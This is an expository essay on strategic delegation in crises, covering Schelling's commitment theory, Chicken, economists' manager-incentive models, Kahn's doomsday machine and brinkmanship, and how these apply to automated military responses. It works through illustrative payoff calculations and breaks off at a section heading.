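# Strategic delegation games for committing crisis decisions to automated agents

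## Crises, credible threats and automated decisions

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to an agent whose goals or rules differ from one's own, to change what a rival does. In an international crisis, the agent might be a general with standing orders or a computer wired to a radar network. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have developed it most fully for firms whose owners hire managers with different goals.

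Delegation appeals to states because large threats can be hard to believe. Suppose a government threatens nuclear war if a rival seizes a distant city, and the rival seizes it anyway. The government must choose between losing the city and destroying itself along with the rival. Sensible leaders would give up the city, and the rival can work this out beforehand, so the threat may have no effect. A machine that would launch regardless might frighten the rival more than a sensible leader would.

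The economist Thomas Schelling started from the same weakness in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that nobody doubted American forces would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. The two commitments differed in credibility, which is how strongly the target of a threat believes it will be carried out. More destructive power does not make a threat more credible, and may make it less so if carrying it out would also hurt the side making it.

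Schelling's answer was commitment, which means giving up one's own later choices so that others expect a particular action. He described how a state can do this either by making its reaction unavoidable or by making the consequences of not reacting unbearable for itself. His model for the first method is an army that burns the bridge behind it. An advancing enemy can then no longer hope that the defenders will run, and must consider what they will do when they cannot retreat.

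Leaders have threatened automatic responses without building anything to make them automatic, so they could still have changed their minds. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling granted that somebody might find this intimidating, but he did not want the American government to rest its own threats on a similar ritual, and he suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles able to reach Washington at the time. In October 1962 President Kennedy similarly promised a "full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union" for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. The threat conflicted with his own policy of proportionate retaliation, but Schelling thought it not entirely incredible, because merely announcing it made general war somewhat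 likelier if a missile were launched.

Preset responses suit deterrence, which uses a threat to prevent an action, better than compellence, which uses one to bring an action about. The word "compellence" seems to come from *Arms and Influence*, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). Schelling explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters, because any oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. It is harder to make a parked car move, because the approaching driver must go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other person can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat such as "if you cross this line" is easier to automate because it already contains the trigger and can stay in place indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a deadline and usually has to be in motion before anyone believes it.

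A rival can erode a deterrent threat in small steps. Schelling's example is a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. No single step seems worth a punishment. A preset rule has to put the threshold somewhere, and a rival who learns where it is can stop just short of it. Schelling thought a reputation for occasionally unreasonable reactions might discourage these small violations, but it would be strange to want that quality in a machine that controls weapons.

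### Who or what makes the decision

The principal is the state or owner that hands over a decision, and the delegate is the person, rule or machine that makes it. An override is a human's ability to stop or change an automated response after its activation. It protects the principal from a response to a mistake, but it also gives the rival a reason to press on in the hope that somebody will use it.

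States tried to remove overrides long before they could hand decisions to computers. Schelling cites a Swiss order of April 1940, distributed to every soldier, to treat any announcement that Switzerland would not resist an attack as enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize after an armed attack even if the government gave no order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. Schelling thought the main purposes were discipline and morale. Still, an invader who knew of the Norwegian directive could not expect to end resistance by capturing the cabinet and dictating a surrender.

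Machine agents are usually classified by the human's role. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) describes the version Human Rights Watch uses. A human "in the loop" selects and engages the targets. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that selects and engages targets by itself, and can veto its choices. A human "out of the loop" has no role once the system is running.

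A system that gives a person a veto is hard to classify. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that defends against incoming missiles, and crews can set it to fire automatically because the ship could be lost while they wait for a sailor's approval. Having a veto without time to use it is close to having none. Habit can have a similar effect. Leys describes friendly-fire incidents in the Iraq War involving the Patriot missile defense system, whose operators had learned to trust its software when threats moved too fast for them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to the whole classification because control shifts between person and machine from task to task within one mission. That objection is fair as a point about engineering, but the narrower question in a crisis is whether anyone can still back down after the rival has moved, and whether the rival thinks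 they can.

Commitment also depends on the type of system the principal installs. An automated rule is a preset instruction that turns sensor readings or an opponent's moves into a military response without a new human decision. The principal can write the rule down and publish it. A learned policy gets its responses from training on data or repeated play, so nobody has written them line by line. Leys's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top player at the board game Go in 2017 and whose games against itself struck experts as alien. He argues that some unpredictability is unavoidable in autonomous weapons, since a more adaptable opponent could easily defeat a perfectly predictable one. This complicates commitment, because the rival is supposed to expect a particular action, and even the owner of a learned policy may be unsure what it will do.

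Other systems only advise. Leys mentions a study sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which battle-management software recommends courses of action to commanders in an air war. Such software may change what a commander believes or how fast he acts, but it does not commit him to anything because he remains free to ignore it. The type of system also doesn't determine the human role, since a fixed rule may come with a human veto and a learned policy may run unsupervised.

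### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Chicken is the standard model of a crisis in which each side hopes the other will back down. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants to hold course while the other swerves, but the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. In the version below, a state and its rival each choose to yield or stand firm. Each cell lists the state's payoff first and its rival's second.

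| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **State yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **State stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The numbers are illustrative and measure no real crisis. Their order makes the game Chicken; their size determines how often war occurs.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two obvious equilibria. In one, the state stands firm and the rival yields, and in the other, the rival stands firm and the state yields. Each side prefers a different one, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur. In the third equilibrium, the only symmetric one, both sides choose at random.

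To find it, let *p* be the probability that the rival stands firm. The state's expected payoffs are then:

- from standing firm: 1 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 1 − 11*p*
- from yielding: 0 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = −*p*

The state will leave its choice to chance only if standing firm and yielding have the same expected payoff. Setting 1 − 11*p* = −*p* gives *p* = 0.1, and by symmetry the state also stands firm with probability 0.1. Both sides yield 81 percent of the time, one wins and the other backs down 18 percent of the time, and they go to war 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each side's expected payoff is −0.1, a little worse than the 0 they would get if both yielded.

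Governments don't decide on war at random, so the 0.1 is commonly read as each side's uncertainty about whether the other will stand firm. On that reading, the model has an implication that advocates of nuclear deterrence will like, which is that war becomes less likely as it becomes more destructive. If each side loses *c* in a war instead of 10 (with *c* larger than 1), the probability of standing firm is 1/*c* and the probability of war is 1/*c*². With a loss of 1,000, war occurs once in a million crises. This result follows from the algebra, but it assumes that both sides calculate correctly and doesn't predict how frightened people would act.

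The prisoner's dilemma differs from Chicken only in the order of the two worst outcomes, but this changes how the sides behave. Each side most prefers to stand firm while the other yields, followed by both yielding, both standing firm, and yielding while the other stands firm. If war in the table gave each side −0.5 instead of −10, it would be better than backing down alone (−1), and each side would do better to stand firm whatever the other did. Both would then stand firm and get −0.5, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both yielded.

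Commitment is useful in Chicken because a rival who expects firmness will yield. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival stands firm either way, so a state gains nothing by committing to do the same. Two states can end up with an outcome neither likes without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that Hobbes's "war of every man against every man" is not one, because most of Hobbes's people would keep the peace if they were sure their neighbors would, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would attack even then.

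### The driver without a steering wheel

In Chicken, then, a state would like its rival to be certain that it will stand firm. The best-known illustration is a driver who, at high speed and in full view of the other car, pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver must now choose between swerving, for −1, and crashing, for −10, so he swerves. Giving up the ability to steer raises the first driver's payoff from −0.1 to 1, lowers his rival's from −0.1 to −1, and reduces the probability of a crash from 0.01 to zero.

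People often attribute the image to Schelling. Brewminate (2025), a popular website and not a strong authority, credits it to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn in the 1960s. Kahn did compare escalation to Chicken, according to a review of his book *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books. In either case, the reasoning is Schelling's. He borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the last moment at which one party could still prevent a collision, and argued that in strategy the side that leaves that chance to the other often has the advantage. A preset military response is an attempt to do this with hardware. The usual example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on launch orders after the death of the leadership.

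Throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver sees it go, believes there is no spare, and can still turn. Suppose that, for whatever reason, he fails to swerve with probability *e*. The committed driver's expected payoff is then (1 − *e*) − 10*e*, or 1 − 11*e*. At *e* = 0.1 this is −0.1, the same as if he had kept the wheel, but a crash is ten times as likely. With these payoffs, the tactic gives him no advantage if his rival fails to swerve at least one time in ten.

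Both drivers may also have the same idea, in which case each gets −10. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's version of the problem, in which two people bargaining by letter each commit to a price by signing, and neither knows until the post arrives that the other has already signed. They describe a similar problem in the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts to stake a claim. According to the historical account they cite, neither government wanted a war. But local commanders acted in ways neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down.

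Malfunction is another risk. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, the film that made the game of chicken famous, one driver goes over the cliff because his sleeve catches in the car door, a detail mentioned in a New Statesman discussion of how easily the game goes wrong. He had not committed himself to anything, and a machine that mistook a flock of birds for a missile attack would put its owner in much the same position.

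There has not been a nuclear crisis between two automated powers, so evidence on whether the driver's trick works for states comes from mathematical models, history, survey experiments, wargames and computer experiments. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not describe any actual government. The historical record shows what states built and what their officials feared, but it is thin, and it is hard to tell whether deterrence prevented a war or nobody intended to start one. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of the word "automated" on what respondents believe, but few respondents have authority over missiles. Wargames put people under some pressure, but usually have few participants and no real stakes. Computer experiments can repeat a simulated crisis thousands of times, but the results are primarily evidence about the programs that played it.

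## How economists model delegation to an agent with different goals

In the 1980s several economists asked why a company's owners, who want profit, might pay a manager to pursue something else. Critics of standard theory had long argued that real firms seemed to pursue sales as well as profit. Owners might have lost control of their managers, but they might also want managers who behave this way. A manager whose pay rises with sales will produce a lot, and a competitor who knows about this pay arrangement may respond by producing less.

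### The two-stage game

The standard models appear in a 1985 paper by Vickers (summarized in Meccheri and Fanti, 2012), Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). Two owners each choose a pay contract for their own manager. The managers then learn both contracts and compete in the market. The owners care only about profit and can influence the outcome only through the contracts they choose.

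In Fershtman and Judd's version, each manager tries to maximize

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

and the owner chooses α. (Vickers rewarded the number of units sold instead of revenue.) If α is 1, the manager wants exactly what the owner wants. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the expression simplifies to revenue − α × cost. A manager with an α of 0.75 therefore behaves as if a unit that costs 60 to make cost only 45, and he makes more units than the owner would.

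Suppose two firms make the same product at 60 a unit and choose how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 120 minus the total number of units on the market, so each unit earns 60 minus total output. A manager who wants only profit does best by subtracting his competitor's output from 60 and producing half of what is left. The results depend on the contracts:

- If neither owner rewards sales, each firm makes 20 units, each unit earns 20, and each owner gets 400.
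- If one owner rewards sales, his best choice is an α of 0.75. His manager makes 30 units and the competitor cuts back to 15. Each unit now earns only 15, but the owner who rewarded sales gets 450 and the other gets 225.
- If both owners reward sales, each chooses an α of 0.8. Each firm makes 24 units, each unit earns 12, and each owner gets 288.

The 400 and 288 come from Fershtman and Judd's formulas for profit, and the lopsided case follows from the same equations.

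Rewarding sales raises the owner's profit only because the competitor cuts output in response. If the competitor had stayed at 20 units, the aggressive manager's 30 units would have earned 10 each, for a profit of 300, and the owner would have done better not to reward sales.

The owner also couldn't get the 450 by announcing that he would make 30 units. If the competitor believed him and made 15, the owner's most profitable output would be 22.5 units, for a profit of about 506, so he would want to break his word. The competitor can work this out and will stay at 20. A government that threatens nuclear war over a distant city has the same problem, because carrying out the threat won't be in its interest when the time comes. The contract solves the problem by giving the decision to somebody who wants to make 30 units.

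| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner rewards profit only** | 400, 400 | 225, 450 |
| **First owner rewards sales** | 450, 225 | 288, 288 |

Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whether the other owner does (288 against 225) or doesn't (450 against 400), yet both would earn more, 400 each, if neither did. The choice of contracts is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The table lets owners adjust α to what the other is doing, but the dilemma would remain if they couldn't. If the only sales contract available had an α of 0.8, the 450 and 225 would become 448 and 256, and both owners would still reward sales and earn 288.

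In a market, customers benefit from this because the price falls from 80 to 72, and Fershtman and Judd count the result as more efficient than ordinary Cournot competition. A crisis between two states has no customers who could benefit in this way.

One way out of the dilemma is a preset rule. If an owner orders his manager to make exactly 20 units no matter what, an aggressive competitor can no longer make that manager retreat. The competitor can then do no better than make 20 units himself, and both owners get 400. Fershtman and Judd pointed out that this is also an equilibrium if the owners know demand and costs in advance, and that owners would have good reason to settle on it, but set it aside because real owners face uncertainty and want a manager who can respond to events. That flexibility also lets a competitor pressure the manager into retreating. A state choosing between a rigid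 rule and an adaptable system faces a similar tradeoff.

### When a gentler delegate is better

The result reverses if the firms sell different products, such as two brands of coffee, and compete by setting prices. When one firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other brand, and the competitor can then raise its price too. Each owner therefore wants a manager who charges more than the owner would. In Fershtman and Judd's contract, this requires an α above 1, which makes the manager behave as if costs were higher than they are.

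For example, suppose a firm sells 26.4 − *m* + 0.8*n* units, where *m* is its own markup over cost and *n* is its competitor's. If both managers simply maximize profit, each charges a markup of 22 and each owner gets 484. If both owners choose their best contracts, each manager treats a unit as costing 9.6 more than it does, the markups rise to 30 and each owner gets 612. If only one owner does this, he gets about 502 and the other gets about 579, so the owner who did nothing gains more. Each owner still benefits from changing the contract whatever the other does, because his profit rises from 484 to about 502 if the other does not change hers and from about 579 to 612 if she does. These figures are only an illustration, but Fershtman and Judd proved that the result goes in this direction for demand of this general form. Like them, Sklivas found that firms behaved more like perfect competitors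 when they chose quantities and more like colluders when they chose prices.

Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* if a more aggressive move by one side makes the other side's best response less aggressive, as when firms compete on quantity. Actions are *strategic complements* if such a move makes the best response more aggressive, as when firms compete on price and one price cut prompts another. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, applied the distinction to firms that sell in two markets. An aggressive move in one market can change a firm's costs in the other, and whether competitors' reactions there help or hurt the firm depends partly on whether the products are strategic substitutes or complements.

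A more aggressive delegate helps his principal when actions are strategic substitutes, because the rival retreats. When actions are strategic complements, an aggressive delegate provokes the rival, and the principal does better with a gentler one. Fershtman and Judd noted that two competitors may need opposite kinds of manager. If one firm sets a price while the other must set its quantity, the price-setter wants an aggressive manager and the quantity-setter may want a restrained one.

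Chicken is a game of strategic substitutes, since the best response to a driver who holds his course is to swerve. But committing oneself in Chicken need not lead to the same prisoner's dilemma as rewarding sales. An owner who faces an aggressive manager gets 288 by hiring one too and 225 by not doing so. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a state that faces a committed rival gets −10 by also committing and −1 by yielding, so a state that sees its rival's commitment in time has a good reason not to copy it.

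There is some field evidence that companies react to each other's pay contracts. Bloomfield found that firms adjusted their own production when their competitors disclosed that they paid executives partly on revenue, but found no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts. The evidence is descriptive, so it can't rule out other explanations, but it fits the theory's requirement that the other side knows about the contract.

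### Leaders who gain more from war than their citizens

Citizens choosing a leader face much the same problem as owners choosing a manager. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A general who would get a fifth of the spoils but owns a tenth of the wealth at risk has a bias of 2. A leader whose two shares are equal has a bias of 1, and his incentives for war match those of the country as a whole.

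"Political Bias and War" proves that two unbiased leaders will never fight if one country can pay the other and the recipient can commit to keeping the peace. War destroys wealth, so some payment always leaves both better off than fighting. But citizens may then prefer a biased leader, because a leader who seems eager to fight can collect larger payments.

In their example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the loser hands over 40 to the winner. Each country can choose a leader with a bias of 1, meaning unbiased, or 3. Two unbiased leaders keep the peace, and each country keeps its 100. A leader with a bias of 3 can extract 10 from an unbiased one, which leaves the countries with 110 and 90. Two leaders with a bias of 3 go to war, which leaves each country with an expected wealth of 90.

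Jackson and Morelli call this a Hawk-Dove game, another name for Chicken, and conclude that one country will choose a biased leader while the other does not. With their numbers, however, a country that faces a biased leader is indifferent between paying and fighting, because it expects to have 90 either way. If the bias were slightly below 3, the payment would be slightly below 10 and paying would be better. They also find equilibria with war, in which each country picks an extreme leader only because it expects the other to do so, but they consider these less reasonable.

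A biased leader is useful only if the rival can make a concession that settles the dispute. Jackson and Morelli find that without payments, citizens always want an unbiased leader, because a biased one can only start wars they would rather avoid. The same should hold for an aggressive machine, which is of little use to its owner if it cannot recognize or accept a concession.

Citizens must also choose their leader before they know what the next crisis will look like. In another of the paper's examples, one country chooses its leader first, without knowing whether the loser of a war will hand over 40 or 60. A leader with a bias of 3 is ideal if the stake is 40 but causes a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 always avoids war but gains the country only 5 when the stake is 40. The country does better with a bias of 3 once the chance of the smaller stake is above 80 percent, so it will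 accept a risk of war of up to one in five. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model respond more cautiously to some kinds of uncertainty. They distort their managers' incentives less when they can't predict costs and the two firms' costs are unrelated.

In *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, Krainin and Slinkman (2017) extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. They found that a country that can select its leader will always choose one biased toward war, and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay. A period of calm after a state appoints an aggressive delegate is therefore weak evidence that the choice was safe.

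### Fear, and the lack of it

An order to an army resembles an automated rule more closely than a leader with unusual tastes does. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two states that share a disputed territory. Each can challenge the other by irrevocably ordering its military to cross the dividing line and occupy more of the territory. If both challenge, there is a conflict, and if only one does, the other can concede or fight. Each state knows its own cost of challenging but not its rival's.

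In the model, a conflict like this has strategic substitutes when the cost of conflict is high, which fits the view of the Cold War as a series of games of Chicken. It has strategic complements when the cost is low, provided that moving first is a large advantage and each extra piece of land is worth less than the one before. Losing land then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so a state that expects a challenge has more reason to make one.

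A delegate that frightens the other state may keep the peace when aggressive actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each state is less inclined to be aggressive if it expects aggression from the other. States in this case challenge each other because they aren't afraid enough. If the actions are strategic complements, so that expecting aggression makes a state more aggressive, the same delegate makes war more likely because states attack out of fear.

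In the simple version of Chicken, war became rarer as it became more destructive. But Baliga and Sjöström found that, even with substitutes, a higher cost of conflict can make conflict more likely, because each state expects its rival to concede more to avoid a war and is therefore more tempted to challenge it. They suggest that this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars.

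The high cost of nuclear war creates strategic substitutes only if a state can avoid conflict by giving way. Baliga and Sjöström note that if states instead feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could produce complements. *Causes of War* describes how fear can then spread. If there is a small chance that a state's rival will attack no matter what, the states that find attacking least costly attack first to protect themselves. This gives states with somewhat higher costs a reason to attack too, and under some assumptions every state ends up attacking, though all would have preferred peace on both sides.

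A machine that might strike first would be the kind of rival that starts this process, but one that only retaliates would not, if the other side could be sure of that.

### Delegation as a commitment to restraint

States can also divide a decision to make themselves *less* threatening. In *Self-Containment*, Adam and Sekeris (2010) consider a state in which one official, the Smith, chooses how many weapons to buy and another, the General, chooses whether to attack. Because the General isn't certain what the Smith has bought, he may hesitate to attack even when his army is strong. The rival knows this and has less reason to arm, which in turn gives the Smith less reason to arm.

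Adam and Sekeris find that war is certain if one person makes both decisions in each state. If both states divide the decisions between different people, peace becomes possible, but only if their shares of the territory are not too unequal, since a state with a small share would rather fight for more. If only one state divides them, either the centralized state always attacks or there is some chance of peace.

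The government in this mechanism keeps the peace by keeping its own General badly informed. The General can still receive reports from the Smith, as long as they are sometimes wrong. A command system that gave whoever decides on war a perfect count of the available weapons would remove the doubt that restrains them.

Adam and Sekeris tested the idea on international disputes between 1975 and 2001. They counted a state as centralized if its head of state or defense minister was a military officer, because they expected information about weapons to flow more freely in such states. Compared with pairs of decentralized states, pairs with one centralized state were 80 percent more likely to have a militarized dispute, and pairs with two were 136 percent more likely. They report that the result holds after controlling for the peacefulness of democracies and officers' personal interest in war. However,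 having an officer in charge is a crude measure of how well a government shares information, and military governments differ from civilian ones in many other ways.

### From firms to states and machines

Whether a rival will retreat or hit back is a question for states as much as for firms. Other parts of the theory, such as the contract, carry over less well. Courts will enforce a manager's contract, and Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change it, but no court can stop a government from reprogramming its own missile system during a crisis. A machine has the advantage of not negotiating its terms. But this also removes a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, because Fanti, Gori and Sodini showed in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that when managers bargain with owners over their contracts, owners may end up not rewarding sales at all.

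Agreements between states are also hard to enforce, so a rival that gives way may still be attacked. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a payment of 8 would prevent war, but a payment of 10 makes the recipient strong enough to attack anyway.

The managers in the economists' models also know demand, both firms' costs and each other's contracts by the time they compete. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption partly by arguing that managers who competed repeatedly would learn one another's incentives. But states can rarely be sure how much a rival values a piece of territory, and nuclear crises are too rare and dangerous to be a good way to learn this. A rival may also be unable to see that a state has delegated at all.

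The most important difference is that firms survive their mistakes. The worst result in the table of contracts is a profit of 225, and an owner who dislikes it can write a new contract next year. Even the loser of a war in Jackson and Morelli's example keeps half its wealth. In Chicken, if each side loses 10 in a war, the committed driver's advantage disappears when the other driver fails to swerve one time in ten, and if each side loses 1,000, one time in a thousand is enough.

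## Models of threats carried out by chance or by machine

A state that automates its response can make retaliation certain, or it can install a device that leads to war with a chosen probability. Either system can also malfunction and start an unintended war. These three possibilities affect a rival in different ways, and strategists had worked out most of the differences by 1960.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

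Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the purest case of certain retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors across the United States and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Nobody could stop it, so a Soviet leader could not hope that an American president would lose his nerve.

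Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, a Doomsday Machine would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack. He then extended the idea to lesser offenses: the United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the machine's computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

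Kahn meant the Doomsday Machine as a caricature, and had once been wary of discussing it in case "some colonel" drew up a formal requirement for one. According to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine is frightening and inexorable, and at his guess of $10 billion it might be cheap. But nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed it would kill everyone before a human could intervene. Kahn didn't think giving the decision back to humans would rescue the idea, because he doubted any country would pay billions to give a few people that power over the world.

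A less destructive machine has a similar weakness. Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to seize something from a defender, with the payoffs of the earlier game of Chicken. A seizure gives the challenger 1 and the defender −1, war gives each of them −10, and both get 0 if there is no challenge. A machine that always retaliates would stop any challenger who understood it. But the challenger may misread the warning or already have committed itself, and the defender then loses 10. As with the driver who throws away his steering wheel, the defender gains nothing from the tactic once it fails one time in ten.

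### Schelling's lottery

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, Schelling showed that a state can reduce this cost by threatening a chance of war. Let *r* be the probability that a challenge leads to war. The challenger's expected payoff from going ahead is then:

1 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r* = 1 − 11*r*

The challenger's expected payoff is negative once *r*, the chance of war, exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If the challenger would lose *X* in a war, the threshold is 1/(1 + *X*), so a challenger who would lose 100 should refrain once the chance of war exceeds about 1 percent.

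| Chance of war after a challenge | Challenger's expected payoff from challenging | Defender's expected payoff if challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | −1 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −1.45 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

A 10 percent lottery is enough to stop this challenger, and if the challenge comes anyway, the defender's expected loss is much smaller than under certain retaliation. If the challenger goes ahead one time in twenty despite the threat, the chance of war is one in twenty with certain retaliation and one in two hundred with the lottery. The lottery is worth having even if the threat fails about half the time.

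This comparison assumes that a smaller threat fails no more often than a larger one, which Schelling called a somewhat special assumption. It holds if some burglars steal for money and stop at a modest chance of prison, while the rest steal for fun and would ignore any threat. It also holds if the warning never reaches the challenger. But if challengers' payoffs differ by degrees, weaker threats deter fewer of them. A challenger who would lose only 5 in a war is deterred only if the chance of war is above one in six, so certain retaliation would stop it but the 10 percent lottery would not. A state unsure of its rival's payoffs therefore has some reason to set the chance higher than 1/11.

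The lottery also has a credibility problem. Once a challenge has come, the defender loses 1.9 in expectation by running a 10 percent lottery and 1 by conceding, so it would rather turn the lottery off. The defender is less tempted to back out of the lottery than out of certain war, since doing so reduces its expected loss by 0.9 instead of 9, but a challenger who understands the payoffs will still expect it to back out.

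Schelling argued that a threat of retaliation has to leave something to chance, meaning that the final decision is partly outside the control of the leader who makes the threat. He did not think it was enough for a leader to announce that he *may* retaliate, because the leader would be admitting that he may not and that the choice is still his.

Thomas Schelling's ideal device was a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with a probability that the Soviets know, the box does something certain to provoke total war. It keeps running until they meet the owner's demands, and the owner cannot stop it. He never has to decide on war, so the threat doesn't depend on anyone believing that he would. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be safer the more automatic the mechanism is, because the rival has less reason to prolong the crisis in the hope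 that the owner will give in. Governments can make a crisis dangerous without a computer, but they may want to stop once the danger is real, whereas the machine keeps the risk of war going.

Kahn's machine is supposed to do nothing until an attack, whereas the box endangers both sides as soon as the owner switches it on. If the rival needs three days to comply, a daily risk of 1 percent adds up to about a 3 percent chance of war before then. A daily risk of 20 percent adds up to about 49 percent, so war would be about as likely as compliance. Too high a risk can therefore defeat the purpose of a compellent threat even when the rival is willing to comply.

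Schelling compares this with a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat can work because the risk of a crash rises gradually with speed. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would have no reason to go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

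### Malfunction as a deterrent

Schelling thought that ordinary governments already resembled the black box in some ways. When a crisis puts forces on alert, a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic becomes more likely to start a war. A Soviet leader who noticed this might hold back even if he was sure that no American president would choose to go to war over the issue. The threat would keep its force even if he took the risk once and nothing happened, because surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

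The risk of a malfunction deters a challenge only if the challenge raises that risk. Suppose a faulty launch system is equally likely to start a war whether or not the rival makes a challenge. Staying quiet then offers the rival no protection, so the risk gives it no reason to hold back. If the chance of war is 2 percent when the rival stays quiet, it must rise to about 11 percent after a challenge to deter one. A state known for unreliable missiles may therefore frighten everyone without gaining any influence.

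Schelling also considered threats that are carried out by accident even though the other side has complied. His example is a watchdog that bites innocent passersby in proportion to how readily it bites trespassers. Suppose the risk of an accidental war is a fifth of the risk that the machine would respond to a real challenge. A machine that always retaliates against challenges then has a 20 percent chance of starting a war with a compliant rival. Its owner's expected loss is 2, compared with a loss of 1 from conceding. If the machine instead retaliates with 10 percent probability, the accidental risk is 2 percent and the expected loss is 0.2.

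This advantage of the lottery depends on where the fault is. If faulty sensors report an attack and the computer then runs the same lottery it would run after a real one, lower odds of launch also make accidental war less likely. But lower odds don't reduce the risk from a fault that launches the missiles without running the lottery.

Historians disagree about how often governments lose control of events, and Schelling's theory depends on the answer. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), a discussion among scholars of international relations, notes that his strategy relies on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. It also mentions the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning to strategists about lofty abstractions. If leaders can nearly always stop a war that none of them wants, an alert may be too safe to put much pressure on a rival.

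### Waiting for the rival to quit

Brinkmanship is coercion by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom. Two people roped together go down it, and neither knows exactly how likely they are to slip on the next step. In *Arms and Influence* he described such crises as competitions in risk taking.

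Formal models of brinkmanship include those in Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) and Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). In round-by-round versions, a state can concede, or stay and expose both sides to some chance of war. Powell assumes that neither state knows how resolved the other is, so a state may accept a risk it dislikes in the hope that its rival will concede first.

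A one-round simplification, with the same illustrative payoffs, shows how much risk this can justify. The state can concede now, for −1, or run a risk *r* of war. If there is no war, the rival quits with probability *q*, and otherwise the state concedes after all. The expected payoff from staying is:

−10*r* + (1 − *r*) × [*q* − (1 − *q*)]

If the rival is equally likely to quit or stay, the bracketed term is zero and staying is worth −10*r*, so the state will accept a risk of up to 10 percent rather than concede immediately. This limit falls to about 5 percent if the rival has a 25 percent chance of quitting, and to about 2 percent if that chance is 10 percent.

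These limits depend on the order of events. If the rival decides before the danger begins, war is a risk only when the rival refuses to quit, and a state facing even odds will accept a risk of about 22 percent. A machine that warns the rival and waits for an answer is therefore more attractive to its owner than a black box with the same odds, at least if the rival believes the warning.

A rival that has stayed in a crisis for several rounds is probably one of the more determined ones. The state then has less reason to hope that the rival will quit in the next round, so it should accept less risk, but each further step is more dangerous. A moderately determined state will eventually give up if war doesn't come first. The danger accumulates even if neither side wants war, since five rounds with a 5 percent risk each add up to a 23 percent chance of war.

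Standard accounts of brinkmanship gave military strength almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, revised the model so that using more military power also means accepting more risk. He finds that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* likewise models states that fight a conventional war over something they both want, knowing that it could accidentally escalate into a nuclear exchange.

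*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. One condition is that the operation can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. An automated system that might cross them unexpectedly would be poorly suited to this strategy, even if it fought well.

### Who controls the machine's risk

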